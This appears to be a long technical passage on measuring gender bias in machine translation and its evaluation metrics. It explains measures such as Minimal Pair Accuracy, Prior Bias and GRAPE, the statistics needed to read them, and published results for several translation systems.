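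Filandrianos and colleagues calculate these percentages by dividing each difference by the range of scores that the metric produced, but for one metric, UvA-MT, the average is 104%. Two scores can't differ by more than the full range, so the range must come from something narrower than the individual scores, perhaps from averages. This doesn't affect the direction of the differences, but it makes the percentages unreliable for ranking the metrics.

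UvA-MT probably also explains a result that Filandrianos and colleagues found puzzling. For seven target languages, the differences were about nine points larger with English sources than with Finnish ones, but for Greek, Spanish, French and Portuguese they were hardly larger. UvA-MT was run only on English sources. If the averages for the seven languages include it and those for the other four don't, its 104% alone would add about nine points to the seven. The paper describes the metric as covering all the target languages, so this is a guess, but the arithmetic fits closely.

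Icelandic has the largest differences with English sources, 26.1%, because the pairs themselves are faulty. Few Icelandic job titles have a feminine form, and according to *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, many of the pairs contain wrong or invented ones. A metric should give a lower score to a translation with an invented word.

Pairs written by professional translators avoid that problem, and metrics show the same bias on them. *Watching the Watchers* (Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 metrics on such pairs in eight languages. When the source had no gender cue, nearly all the metrics scored the masculine version higher. When the source had a cue, most made more mistakes for women than for men. xCOMET XL, for example, scored the wrong gender higher in 10% of pairs, and did so 1.8 times as often for women as for men.

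Some metrics looked fair only because they couldn't distinguish masculine from feminine translations. Mistral 7B, a language model that Zaranis and colleagues asked to grade translations, gave nearly equal scores to masculine and feminine versions when the source left the gender ambiguous. But when the previous sentence made the gender clear, it gave the right and wrong versions the same score 85% of the time. A test of metrics therefore needs pairs with a gender cue as well as pairs without one.

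Small differences in score can have large effects when a metric is used to filter training data. Zaranis and colleagues tested a filter that keeps only Italian translations scoring at least 0.8 on the metric CometKiwi 23 XXL, a typical threshold for training data. It keeps 75% of the masculine versions and 63% of the feminine ones, though the two differ only in gender. Using a metric to choose among 50 candidate translations made much less difference. The gap between masculine and feminine forms in the output of TowerInstruct, a translation model, was 45.7 points without a metric and 46.8 or 43.5 with one, depending on the metric.

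Newer metrics have the same fault. *FairQE* (2026) tested five metrics on six languages and found that feminine versions of ambiguous sentences scored lower than masculine ones in every case, by between 0.1% and 10%. To correct this, it also has a language model grade the translation, and gives that grade more weight the more the metric's score changes with the gender. For CometKiwi 22 in French, this reduced the gap from 2.2% to 1.4%. The gain was larger in Hindi when the source contained a gender cue. There, CometKiwi 22 scored the correct version higher 55.3% of the time, little better than chance, while the combined method did so 74.0% of the time.

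## Turning pairs into a measurement

After reading the translations, a tester has a long list of masculine and feminine labels. The established summary of these labels is gender accuracy. Two newer measures, Minimal Pair Accuracy (MPA) and Prior Bias, capture information that gender accuracy misses. A system can do well on one of the three measures and badly on another.

### Counting sentences and counting pairs

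Gender accuracy looks at single sentences with a gender cue. MPA, which Manna and colleagues introduced in 2025, looks at he/she pairs.

gender accuracy = translations with the right gender / sentences with a gender cue

MPA = pairs with the right gender in both translations / all he/she pairs

Suppose a system translates 200 he/she pairs and every translation shows a gender.

| Role noun with *he* | Role noun with *she* | Pairs | Result |
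|---|---|---|---|
| masculine | feminine | 60 | right both times |
| masculine | masculine | 110 | right only with *he* |
| feminine | feminine | 25 | right only with *she* |
| feminine | masculine | 5 | reversed, so wrong both times |

With *he*, the system is right in 60 + 110 = 170 of 200 sentences, or 85%. With *she*, it is right in 60 + 25 = 85, or 42.5%. Its gender accuracy is 255 out of 400, or 63.75%, and its MPA is 60 out of 200, or 30%. The 85% overstates how well the system follows the pronoun, because 110 of those 170 correct answers come from pairs that it also translated as masculine with *she*.

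The two accuracies limit the MPA without fixing it. Adding them counts a pair twice if both translations are right, once if one is right, and not at all if both are wrong. It follows that:

MPA = accuracy with *he* + accuracy with *she* − 100% + share of pairs wrong both times

Here that is 85 + 42.5 − 100 + 2.5 = 30. With these accuracies, MPA can be as low as 27.5%, when no pair is wrong both times (55 pairs right, 115 always masculine, 30 always feminine). It can be as high as 42.5%, the smaller of the two accuracies, because every successful pair needs a correct translation with *she* (85 pairs right, 85 always masculine, 30 reversed).

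Real MPA scores are somewhat above the bottom of the range, because systems get both sentences wrong in some pairs. If all the scores that Manna and colleagues published in 2025 and 2026 cover the same pairs, this happened in 8% to 16% of pairs, depending on the model. It would be odd for a system to follow the pronoun in the wrong direction, so many of these are probably translations in which the program found no gender, which it counts as errors.

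A system that chose every gender by tossing a coin would have an MPA of about 25%, not far below 30%. But it would reverse about 50 of 200 pairs, whereas the system in the example reverses 5. The number of reversed pairs is therefore worth reporting next to the MPA.

MPA also doesn't show whether the failures lean masculine or feminine. If the 110 and the 25 were swapped, the system would have a strong feminine default but the same MPA. Manna and colleagues partly make up for this by splitting the successful pairs into Pro-F, the share whose occupation people associate with women, and Pro-M, the share whose occupation they associate with men. If 45 of the 60 successful pairs were about jobs like *nurse* or *librarian*, Pro-F would be 75%. That would suggest that *he* gets the system to translate *librarian* as masculine more easily than *she* gets it to translate *mechanic* as feminine. But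 Pro-F doesn't show how many pairs succeeded. For OPUS-MT, the weakest model in the 2025 test, it is based on about 97 pairs.

### Prior Bias and what an average conceals

Gender accuracy and MPA both need a cue. Prior Bias, which Manna and colleagues added in 2026, measures what happens without one. They replaced the pronouns in WinoMT with *they* or *them*, adjusted the verbs, and calculated:

masculine share = masculine translations / (masculine + feminine translations)

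If 200 neutral sentences produce 156 masculine nouns, 34 feminine ones and 10 with no detectable gender, the masculine share is 156 / 190, or about 82%, leaving out the 10. The feminine share is the remainder. The he/she pairs offer a rough check on this figure. In the example, the system gave the noun the same gender for both pronouns in 135 pairs, and that gender was masculine in 110 of them, or 81%.

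The average can hide differences in how systems treat individual nouns. Two systems could each translate ten neutral sentences for each of 40 nouns and both have a masculine share of 75%. One might make about three quarters of the sentences masculine for every noun, while the other makes 30 nouns masculine every time and the remaining 10, including *nurse* and *secretary*, feminine every time. Only the second has a stereotype effect. Real systems are closer to the second. The six that Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues tested gave, on average, 293 of 436 occupations the same gender in every text. Prior Bias should therefore be reported with a breakdown by noun.

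### Margins of error

Another 200 pairs would give a somewhat different MPA. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from an unlimited supply of similar questions, and asks how far the score might be from the score on the whole supply. For a yes/no outcome with an observed share s among n questions:

standard error = √(s(1 − s) / n)

95% interval = s ± 1.96 × standard error

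With s = 0.30 and n = 200, the standard error is about 3.2 points, and the interval runs from about 24% to 36%. Halving the width takes four times as many pairs. A margin of three points on either side needs about 900 pairs. WinoMT's 1,584 pairs give a margin of about 2.3 points.

The formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which averages of many observations roughly follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that it suits benchmarks with thousands of examples but gives poor estimates for small ones. For 200 pairs and a score of 30%, a more careful formula, Wilson's interval, gives almost the same answer, 24% to 37%. The simple formula is less reliable for small samples and rare events. If a tester sees no flips in 30 pairs, it gives 0% with no margin of error, but a system that flips on about 11% of pairs could produce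 the same result.

### Testing the lopsided pairs

In the example, 110 pairs were always masculine and 25 always feminine. McNemar's test shows whether a split like this could be chance. If the system were equally accurate with *he* and *she*, a lopsided pair would be as likely to fall on one side as the other, like a tossed coin. The pairs that were right or wrong both times say nothing about the difference, so the test ignores them. For b pairs on one side and c on the other, the statistic is:

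χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Here the test statistic is 85² / 135, or about 53.5. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 in fewer than one test in twenty, and a value as high as 53.5 in fewer than one in a billion. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025), which compares classifiers with this test, subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring, a correction for small samples that gives 52.3 here. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses an exact version that calculates the coin-toss probability directly, which is safer when there are few lopsided pairs. With five or fewer, even a completely one-sided result is not significant at the usual 5% level.

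The same test, applied to the other two counts, checks whether the pronoun influences the system. The gender of the noun changed in 65 pairs, 60 times in the right direction and 5 times in the wrong one. That gives 55² / 65, or about 46.5, so the pronoun clearly does have an influence. The system sometimes follows the pronoun and otherwise mostly defaults to the masculine, and the MPA of 30% alone would not have shown both.

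Ignoring the pairing can understate or overstate the precision of a result. *More accurate tests for the statistical significance of result differences* reports that tests which treat paired results as independent often make a difference look less significant than it is. This is usual when comparing two systems, since both tend to succeed on the easy sentences. With he/she pairs the opposite happens, because a masculine default makes the *he* sentence right and the *she* sentence wrong. The gap between 85% and 42.5% has a margin of error of 9.7 points when the calculation accounts for the pairs, but only 8.5 points when it treats the sentences as 400 separate observations.

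For two systems, pairing saves a lot of work. Suppose that one has an MPA of 30% and the other 35%, and that they disagree on 20% of the pairs. Miller's formula for the number of questions needed to detect a difference δ is, with one translation of each sentence:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (variance of the difference) / δ²

The two constants correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. When both systems translate the same pairs, the variance is 0.20 − 0.05² = 0.1975, and the test needs about 620 pairs. When the systems translate different pairs, the variance more than doubles, and each system needs about 1,370 pairs.

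Miller calculates in an example that detecting a gap of three points takes 969 questions, and suggests at least 1,000 for a new test. The calculation uses 1/9 for the variance of the difference, but the correlation of 0.5 that Miller assumes gives 1/12, which lowers the figure to about 730. The advice is still sensible, because most tests violate the assumption that the questions are independent.

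### Pairs that share a noun or a template

WinoBias covers 40 occupations, so its 1,584 pairs use each about 40 times. If a system always translates *mechanic* as masculine, 40 pairs about mechanics are closer to one observation than to 40. Pairs built from the same template have the same problem. In both cases, the standard error above is too small.

Suppose the 200 pairs cover 20 nouns, with 10 pairs each. If all ten pairs for a noun always came out the same, the test would have only 20 independent observations, and the margin on the MPA would be about 20 points instead of 6. Real data fall between this case and fully independent pairs. For groups of equal size m whose members have correlation ρ, Miller's formula amounts to multiplying the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten pairs per noun and a correlation of 0.2, the variance is 2.8 times as large and the margin grows to about 10.6 points.

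How much the groups add to the uncertainty varies so much between tests that the only way to know is to calculate it with and without them. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that allowing for the groups tripled the standard error, while on another reading test it added only 10%. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas, resampling groups of related pairs instead of single pairs widens the intervals by 11% to 27%.

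The simplest method is a cluster bootstrap, which imitates drawing a new set of nouns:

1. Group the pairs by role noun.
2. Draw 20 nouns at random from the 20, allowing repeats. Some nouns will appear twice or more and others not at all.
3. Keep all ten pairs for each noun drawn, counting them again each time the noun repeats, and calculate the MPA.
4. Do this 10,000 times, then take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

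*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes a stricter version, the hierarchical bootstrap, which also redraws the pairs within each noun and usually gives a wider interval.

Templates need the same treatment. *SameFact* (2026), a test of how models respond to the same safety facts in different interfaces, resamples 43 template families and repeats the analysis leaving out one family at a time. A gender test can do the same with nouns. If the MPA drops from 30% to 22% when *librarian* is left out, the result depends too much on that noun.

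Resampling by noun makes sense when the tester wants to draw conclusions about role nouns in general. A tester who only cares about the 20 job titles on a company's website doesn't need to generalise to other nouns, and can resample the pairs within each noun instead.

### Testing many nouns at once

Breaking results down by noun requires many significance tests. If a tester checks 40 nouns at the 5% level and the system has no gender preference for any of them, about two will still look significant, and the chance of at least one false alarm is 87%. In 2018, Prates and colleagues ran a test for each combination of language and occupation category, so the number of tests grew quickly across twelve languages.

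Of the two common corrections, Holm's method limits the chance of even one false alarm, while the Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the findings. With 40 tests, Holm's method sorts the p-values (the probabilities of results at least this extreme by chance) from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/40, the next with 0.05/39 and so on, and stops at the first failure. The Benjamini–Hochberg method compares the kth smallest p-value with 0.05 × k/40 and counts every result up to the largest p-value that passes as a finding.

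Suppose the five smallest of 40 p-values are 0.0004, 0.0010, 0.0020, 0.0030 and 0.0060, and the rest are above 0.05. Holm's method finds two nouns significant, because the third p-value, 0.0020, is above its threshold of 0.05/38. Benjamini–Hochberg finds all five significant. Holm suits a claim that a system mishandles a particular noun, while Benjamini–Hochberg suits making a list of nouns for someone to check, where one false entry does little harm. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026) applies Benjamini–Hochberg to 24 tests chosen in advance and labels everything else exploratory, which is good practice.

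Nouns with too little data should be left out of the list. *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (2026) drops any comparison with fewer than 20 lopsided pairs before applying Holm's method, because a test with so few is unlikely to find a difference but still makes the threshold stricter for the rest. Under that rule, the invented test, with 10 pairs per noun, couldn't report results for individual nouns.

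### When the system answers differently each time

These calculations use one translation of each sentence, but a language model may use a different gender if it translates the sentence again. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* argues that evaluations often treat such models as if they always gave the same answer.

Translating a single pair once can easily mislead. Suppose a model makes *counselor* and *nurse* each masculine 70% of the time. The noun makes no difference, yet one translation of each will show a flip in 42% of tests, by the formula 2f(1 − f), where f is the masculine share. A real difference can also go unnoticed. If the shares are 80% for *counselor* and 40% for *nurse*, one translation of each will show no flip 44% of the time.

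The remedy is to translate each sentence many times and compare the share of translations that use a given gender for each noun. With 20 translations of each sentence and a true share near 70%, the margin of error on the difference between the two nouns is about 28 percentage points. With 128 translations of each, it falls to about 11 points.

A test suite with many pairs needs fewer repeats, because most of the variation comes from the choice of sentences, which repeating doesn't reduce. In one of Miller's examples, the model's chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Two answers per question cut the variance of the score by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. In another example, with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable gap between two models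 from about 13 points to about 7.

Translating each sentence in 200 pairs ten times still gives a sample of 200 pairs. The tester has to average the results for each sentence, combine them into one score per pair, and calculate the standard error from the 200 scores. For MPA, a pair's score is the share of correct translations for the *he* sentence multiplied by the share for the *she* sentence. If these are 9 out of 10 and 4 out of 10, the pair scores 0.36, which is the estimated chance that new translations of both sentences would be correct.

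Setting the model's temperature to zero removes the randomness, because the model then always writes the likeliest word. Miller advises against this unless the test is about that setting, since a moderate preference for the masculine would look absolute. If the product people use runs at temperature zero, however, its users do see an absolute preference, and the tester should measure it. Where a model's probabilities are available, reading those of *il* and *la* directly avoids sampling, but it misses sentences in which the gender first appears in another word.

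### Measuring how uncertain the system is

Repeated translations also allow a different kind of measurement. Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, start from two conditions that an unbiased model should meet:

1. When the source settles a person's gender, the model should prefer the translation with that gender.
2. When the source leaves the gender open, the model should be less certain than when the source settles it.

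They draw 128 translations of each sentence. The most direct of their measures is gender entropy. If p is the share of masculine translations and q the share of feminine ones:

H = −(p log₂ p + q log₂ q)

An even split gives −(0.5 × −1 + 0.5 × −1) = 1 bit, the maximum for two genders. A split of 90 to 10 gives 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.47 bits. If all 128 translations have the same gender, the entropy is 0. A split of 10 to 90 has the same entropy as 90 to 10, so entropy shows how uneven the split is but not which gender is more common, and the tester still needs the masculine share.

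For the first condition, they use relative surprisal. The surprisal I of a translation is high when the model rarely produces anything like it.

ΔI = (I(correct) − I(incorrect)) / average of the two

An unbiased model should have a negative relative surprisal, because the correct translation should surprise it less. In one example, a mechanic calls "to inform someone that she had completed the repair", and OPUS-MT made the mechanic feminine in 43 of 128 Spanish translations. If the other 85 were masculine, and surprisal is the negative logarithm of each gender's share, the surprisal is 1.57 for the correct gender and 0.59 for the wrong one. The relative surprisal is +0.91, so the model fails the first condition. After the researchers applied a method for reducing bias, the count rose to 55, which lowers the relative surprisal to +0.40, but the model still fails because the value is positive.

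For the second condition they use relative entropy, which is unrelated to the older statistical measure of the same name:

ΔH = (H(gender settled) − H(gender open)) / average of the two

ΔH, calculated from gender entropy, should also be negative. With the mechanic it is +2, the worst possible value. The Spanish translations were all masculine with *he*, mixed with *she*, and all masculine with *they*, so the model was uncertain only with *she*, where the English is clear about gender.

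The measure has a weakness at the other end. Suppose a model always gets the gender right when there is a cue and writes the masculine 99% of the time when there isn't. The entropy is 0 with a cue and about 0.08 without, so ΔH is −2, the best possible value, even though the model almost always defaults to the masculine. Any increase in uncertainty, however small, satisfies the second condition. Relative entropy can mislead unless it is read alongside the Prior Bias.

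The sampling may also hide small shares. The paper gives a cut-off of 0.2 for the random choice of each word. If this works like most such cut-offs, the model never draws a word with a probability below 20%. A feminine article with a probability of 10% would then never appear, and a 90 to 10 split would look like 100 to 0. This makes the all-masculine results for *they* harder to interpret.

Staliūnaitė and colleagues prefer a third version of entropy that needs no gender labels. It uses a model that turns sentences into numbers to compare the translations, and its value is higher when they are less alike. In Russian translations about a courier, the noun was always masculine but the verb was sometimes feminine. Gender entropy, which is calculated only from the noun, was 0, while the similarity version was 0.65. They then ranked combinations of model and language by relative surprisal. The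 ranking based on the similarity version agreed strongly with gender accuracy (a rank correlation of −0.84, where −1 would be perfect agreement), while the ranking based on gender entropy did not agree significantly.

The similarity version also responds to differences unrelated to gender, such as synonyms. The researchers tuned it to follow gender entropy, and comparing the same sentence with and without a cue cancels some of this noise. For a tester who already has gender labels, gender entropy is easier to understand and check.

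### What counts as fair when the source is ambiguous

MPA has a right answer built in, while Prior Bias needs a reference point before anyone can call a score biased. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues distinguish normative correctness, which compares a system with an ideal such as an even split, from predictive accuracy, which compares it with the real workforce. Their measure, GRAPE, works with either:

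GRAPE = (share of a gender in the translations − reference share) / reference share

The measure is the difference between the system's rate for a gender and a reference rate, divided by the reference rate. A value of 0 means that the system matches the reference, and 1 means that it uses the gender twice as often as the reference. For example, most of the systems tested used the masculine more than 80% of the time when translating texts about secretaries into French. With an even split as the reference, a rate of 80% gives (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.6. In 2023, more than 90% of secretaries in France were women. With a reference of 10% men, the same translations give (0.8 − 0.1) / 0.1 = 7.

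Scores that compare translations with labour statistics become very large when the reference share is small. Farkas and Németh's bias score, which also divides by the size of the minority, has a median of about 1 among the biased occupations and a maximum of 173. Averaging such scores gives a few lopsided occupations far too much weight.

The choice of reference can also reverse a comparison between languages. Against an even split, Google Translate's masculine GRAPE score was 0.92 in French and 0.97 in Greek, so the Greek looked slightly more biased. Scoring the same translations against labour statistics gave 0.89 for French and 0.72 for Greek, because men make up a larger share of the Greek reference.

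Researchers who compare translations with labour statistics also have to choose a country. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* used Basque figures for translations out of Basque, and Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues used figures from France for French, which people speak in many other countries. Farkas and Németh used statistics from both Hungary, for the source language, and the United States, for the target language. Google Translate's pronouns were wrong for 35% of occupations by the Hungarian statistics and 44% by the American ones, although the two sets of occupations were not the same.

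Farkas and Németh use as their standard an "optimal" translator that always writes the majority's pronoun. They also describe a probabilistic one, which writes *she* 60% of the time for a job in which 60% of workers are women. The probabilistic translator seems to reflect the workforce more faithfully, but by their measure its expected error is higher, at 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 60 = 48 points against 40. The measure therefore gives a better score to a system that turns a 60% majority into 100%, which is the exaggeration they set out to detect.

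An even split avoids this, but only if the tester applies it to each noun. A system that always makes twenty male-dominated jobs masculine and twenty female-dominated jobs feminine has an even split overall but an extreme stereotype effect. A system that gives only one answer per sentence can rarely come near an even split for a single noun, which is a fair criticism of giving one answer. Labour statistics are still useful for the narrower claim that a system exaggerates or reverses the real make-up of an occupation, as with the French secretaries.

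The remaining candidate is a neutral form, which gives the reader as much information as the English did. It is the best translation where the target language has a natural one, but a system gets no credit for it under either of the other references. Suppose one system translates 100 ambiguous sentences with 80 neutral forms, 15 masculine and 5 feminine, and another with 75 masculine and 25 feminine. Both have a masculine share of 75% by the Prior Bias formula, but the first added a gender that the English didn't specify 20 times and the second did so 100 times.

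Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues left neutral forms out of GRAPE because fewer than 15% of the translations kept the gender open and labour statistics have no neutral category. A tester can still report the neutral share as a separate figure and calculate Prior Bias on the rest.

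## What the tests have found in translation systems

The first MPA scores date from 2025, when Manna and colleagues ran WinoMT's 1,584 he/she pairs through three open encoder-decoder models translating from English into Italian. OPUS-MT covers only this language pair, NLLB-200 covers 200 languages, and mBART was trained to repair damaged text before it was trained to translate. In 2026 Manna and colleagues added three language models with seven billion parameters each. Llama2 is a general-purpose model from Meta. TowerBase is Llama2 trained further on text that includes translations, and TowerInstruct is TowerBase trained further on translation instructions.

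| Model | Gender accuracy | Accuracy with *he* | Accuracy with *she* | MPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | 42.6 | 70.1 | 20.6 | 6.1 |
| NLLB-200 | 57.0 | 79.6 | 41.8 | 30.2 |
| mBART | 60.9 | 83.2 | 46.5 | 38.5 |
| Llama2 | 48.9 | 80.8 | 23.3 | 13.1 |
| TowerBase | 47.4 | 78.4 | 22.6 | 12.3 |
| TowerInstruct | 58.6 | 72.9 | 52.0 | 36.7 |

All six models got both sentences right in fewer than 40% of pairs, and all did better with *he* than with *she*. TowerBase scored just above the roughly 47% that a system would get by making every noun masculine, and OPUS-MT scored below it. Llama2 got 48.9% of single sentences right but followed the pronoun in only 13.1% of pairs.

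The MPA scores of TowerInstruct and mBART are too close to tell which system did better. Each score has a margin of error of about 2.4 points, which would be wider if it accounted for the pairs sharing the same 40 occupations. This is a disappointing result for TowerInstruct, which is much larger and newer than mBART and matched GPT-4 on several translation benchmarks.

### Mechanics and librarians

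Pro-M is the share of a model's successful pairs that concern jobs associated with men. OPUS-MT's 17.7% therefore comes to only 17 pairs.

About half of the 1,584 pairs concern jobs associated with men, so the published figures also include a separate MPA for each group. In this table and the next, "women's jobs" and "men's jobs" mean jobs that WinoMT treats as stereotypically female or male.

| Model | Successful pairs | Of these, men's jobs | MPA for women's jobs | MPA for men's jobs |
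|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | 97 | 17 | 10% | 2% |
| NLLB-200 | 479 | 148 | 42% | 19% |
| mBART | 609 | 232 | 48% | 29% |
| Llama2 | 207 | 55 | 19% | 7% |
| TowerBase | 195 | 44 | 19% | 6% |
| TowerInstruct | 581 | 288 | 37% | 36% |

Five of the six models followed the pronoun much more often for women's jobs. All three 2025 models got the librarian right with both pronouns. None of them wrote *la meccanica* when the mechanic was *she*, and in 2026 Llama2 and TowerBase never wrote it either.

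"Mechanic" is a slightly unfair example because *la meccanica* also means mechanics, the branch of physics, and appears often in training text with that meaning. But one ambiguous noun can't explain a gap across about twenty occupations.

### What instruction tuning changed

Llama2, TowerBase and TowerInstruct have the same size and architecture, so comparing them helps show what each stage of training does. The extra training that produced TowerBase improves general translation quality, but it did not help with gender. On anti-stereotypical sentences, TowerBase scored 36.6%, slightly below Llama2's 40.1%. The instruction tuning that produced TowerInstruct tripled the MPA and more than doubled accuracy with *she*, while accuracy with *he* fell from 78.4% to 72.9%.

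TowerInstruct's successful pairs are split almost equally between women's jobs and men's jobs, which Manna and colleagues see as support for a shift away from the masculine default. The failures show that the shift was only partial. The MPA and the accuracy with each pronoun are known for both groups of jobs, so subtraction gives the rest (in percent of pairs, rounded).

| Outcome | Women's jobs, TowerBase | Women's jobs, TowerInstruct | Men's jobs, TowerBase | Men's jobs, TowerInstruct |
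|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right with both pronouns | 19 | 37 | 6 | 36 |
| Right only with *he* | 46 | 21 | 83 | 50 |
| Right only with *she* | 23 | 28 | 3 | 4 |
| Wrong with both, or no gender found | 12 | 13 | 9 | 9 |

For men's jobs, TowerInstruct got half of the pairs right only with *he*, which usually means it wrote the masculine both times. That is far below TowerBase's 83%, but still a strong masculine default. For women's jobs, its failures now lean slightly toward the feminine.

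TowerInstruct was less accurate than TowerBase for men, especially men in women's jobs. For these men, such as a male housekeeper, accuracy fell from 64.7% to 58.4%, while for men in men's jobs it fell from 88.5% to 86.5%. Some of the loss may come from the measuring program, which found no gender in 12.8% of TowerInstruct's translations and 10.3% of TowerBase's. The rest seems to come from TowerInstruct using feminine forms more readily.

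The Prior Bias scores also suggest a preference for the masculine. When *they* replaced *he* or *she*, 85.3% of Llama2's gendered translations were masculine, compared with 85.6% of TowerBase's and 75.2% of TowerInstruct's. If half of the jobs in the neutral set are stereotypically female, as they are in the pairs, a model that followed only stereotypes would score about 50%. On that assumption, even if Llama2 made every stereotypically male job masculine, it must also have made about 70% of the stereotypically female jobs masculine to reach 85.3%. For TowerInstruct, the minimum is about 50%.

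Manna and colleagues say they don't know which part of the instruction tuning made the difference. The comparison also covers only one model family and one target language, so it is weak evidence that instruction tuning helps in general.

### Whether accurate models are uncertain when they should be

In 2026 Staliūnaitė and colleagues used WinoMT to test whether four models were less certain about gender when the English left it open. The models were OPUS-MT; a version of it that the researchers had modified to reduce gender bias; M2M100, which translates between any two of 100 languages; and Tower+, a newer, nine-billion-parameter relative of TowerInstruct.

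Each cell below gives the gender accuracy in percent, followed by the relative entropy, which should be negative.

| Model | Spanish | French | Ukrainian | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | 68.0; +0.09 | 64.3; +0.22 | 45.3; −0.10 | 48.6; −0.07 |
| OPUS-MT, debiased | 68.1; +0.09 | 64.8; +0.11 | 46.1; −0.08 | 48.4; +0.08 |
| M2M100 | 70.8; +0.21 | 61.7; +0.15 | 47.8; −0.11 | 48.5; −0.22 |
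| Tower+ | 86.9; −0.09 | 75.8; −0.24 | 57.6; −0.16 | 51.4; −0.14 |

The relative entropies come from applying the paper's formula to the entropies it prints. The paper gives much larger values for Tower+, such as −0.74 in French, but these are plain differences that have not been divided by the average. Dividing by the average shrinks Tower+'s lead but doesn't change the sign of any result.

Staliūnaitė and colleagues conclude that a model's accuracy does not predict whether its uncertainty is appropriate. Tower+ had the best gender accuracy in every language and was the only model with a negative relative entropy in all four. The other models were far more accurate in Spanish and French than in Ukrainian and Russian, yet in Spanish and French they were less certain when the pronoun settled the gender than when it didn't. In Russian, M2M100 got fewer than half of the genders right but had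 a better relative entropy than Tower+. Within a single model, though, the sentences it translated best tended to show less bias.

The good scores in Russian may be misleading. OPUS-MT's Russian translations of the sentence about the mechanic and the repair always had a masculine mechanic, whether the pronoun was *he*, *she* or *they*. The entropies were 0.33, 0.00 and 0.37, which the formula turns into a relative entropy of about −0.77, an excellent score even though the model never used a feminine form. The entropy here measures any difference between translations, so something other than the mechanic's gender was varying. One possibility is number, since the English *they* can mean one person or several. A model that wavers between singular and plural translations would appear properly uncertain about gender.

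Tower+'s results need a similar caution, since a negative relative entropy doesn't rule out a strong masculine default.

Staliūnaitė and colleagues also used mGeNTE, a set of 1,500 sentences without deliberate stereotypes. Half of the sentences leave gender open. Tower+ again had negative values in all four languages tested (Spanish, German, Italian and Greek). Its printed figures for Spanish and Italian are identical to two decimal places, so one of the two rows may be a copying error.

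### What debiasing did

To debias OPUS-MT, Staliūnaitė and colleagues edited the encoder's representations of profession words to remove the component that leans towards one gender. This changed gender accuracy by less than one point in every language. Relative entropy improved in French, barely changed in Spanish, and got worse in Russian.

The effect on *mechanic* varied by language. With *she*, feminine translations rose from 72 out of 128 to all 128 in Ukrainian, rose slightly in Spanish, and hardly changed in French and Russian. With *they*, the translations stayed masculine every time in Spanish, French and Russian, but in Ukrainian they went from always masculine before the change to always feminine after it.

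The Ukrainian model had therefore swapped one default gender for another. Staliūnaitė and colleagues write that their measure counts this as increased bias, but with the entropies they print, the relative entropy for the three mechanic sentences goes from +0.08 to −0.11, which counts as an improvement. Counting the masculine and feminine nouns shows the swap directly.

Across all the sentences, masculine nouns became 8.4% less common in Ukrainian and between 0.9% and 2.5% less common in the other languages. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that OPUS-MT had less Ukrainian training data, which made the model weaker and easier to influence. If so, a debiasing method that works well in one language may not work as well in another.

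### Occupations without any cue

Tests of larger and commercial systems mainly use ambiguous source texts. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues used six systems to translate their 9,805 English texts into French and Greek, and sorted some of the occupations by how masculine or feminine people consider them. Their GRAPE scores, which compare the results with an even split, can be converted directly into the percentage of gendered translations that were masculine.

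| System | French: masculine jobs | French: neutral jobs | French: feminine jobs | Greek: masculine jobs | Greek: neutral jobs | Greek: feminine jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-600M | 98 | 97 | 53.5 | 97 | 97 | 57 |
| NLLB-1.3B | 89.5 | 83.5 | 40.5 | 87.5 | 86 | 57 |
| M2M100 | 97.5 | 98.5 | 71 | 98.5 | 97.5 | 67 |
| EuroLLM | 97.5 | 93.5 | 45.5 | 96 | 89 | 39 |
| Google Translate | 98 | 97.5 | 54.5 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 73 |
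| Claude 3.5 | 97.5 | 93 | 38.5 | 98.5 | 97.5 | 48 |

The systems used masculine forms almost as often for jobs that people consider neutral, such as visual artist and secondary-school teacher, as for jobs they consider masculine, such as miner and judge. This is the masculine default. The systems used masculine forms less often for jobs that people consider feminine, which is the additional effect of stereotypes.

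A figure near 50 in the columns for feminine jobs looks fair only because it averages jobs that systems mostly translated as feminine with jobs they mostly translated as masculine. Nearly every system translated nurses, midwives and cleaning supervisors as feminine, while other feminine jobs came out masculine. Of the 436 occupations in the full test, only about 30 had a gender split between 30% and 70%.

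The ratings behind the three groups come from a 1975 study, but the translations matched them slightly better than they matched recent employment figures. For most systems, an occupation translated with a feminine form in French also tended to get one in Greek, with an average correlation of 0.76. NLLB-1.3B, which used masculine forms least often overall, had the weakest correlation, 0.48.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet also labelled the gender of every translation, including those Claude had written. On a separate set of texts with known genders, its labels were right 98.3% of the time in French and 99.5% in Greek, so any bias towards Claude's translations could have had little effect on the results.

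The newest and broadest of these tests uses translations from Basque, which has no gendered pronouns. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026) tested 15 systems, including Google Translate, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, on 1,827 Basque sentences. Every system preferred masculine forms when translating into Spanish and French.

Women make up 96.5% of housekeepers in the Basque Country, but the average GRAPE scores imply that the systems translated housekeepers as masculine about 85% of the time in Spanish and 90% in French. For hairdressers, who are 86.2% women, the figure was about 95% in both languages. The published score for cashiers would require more than 100% masculine translations, so it must contain a mistake. Nurse was the only occupation that several systems mostly translated as feminine.

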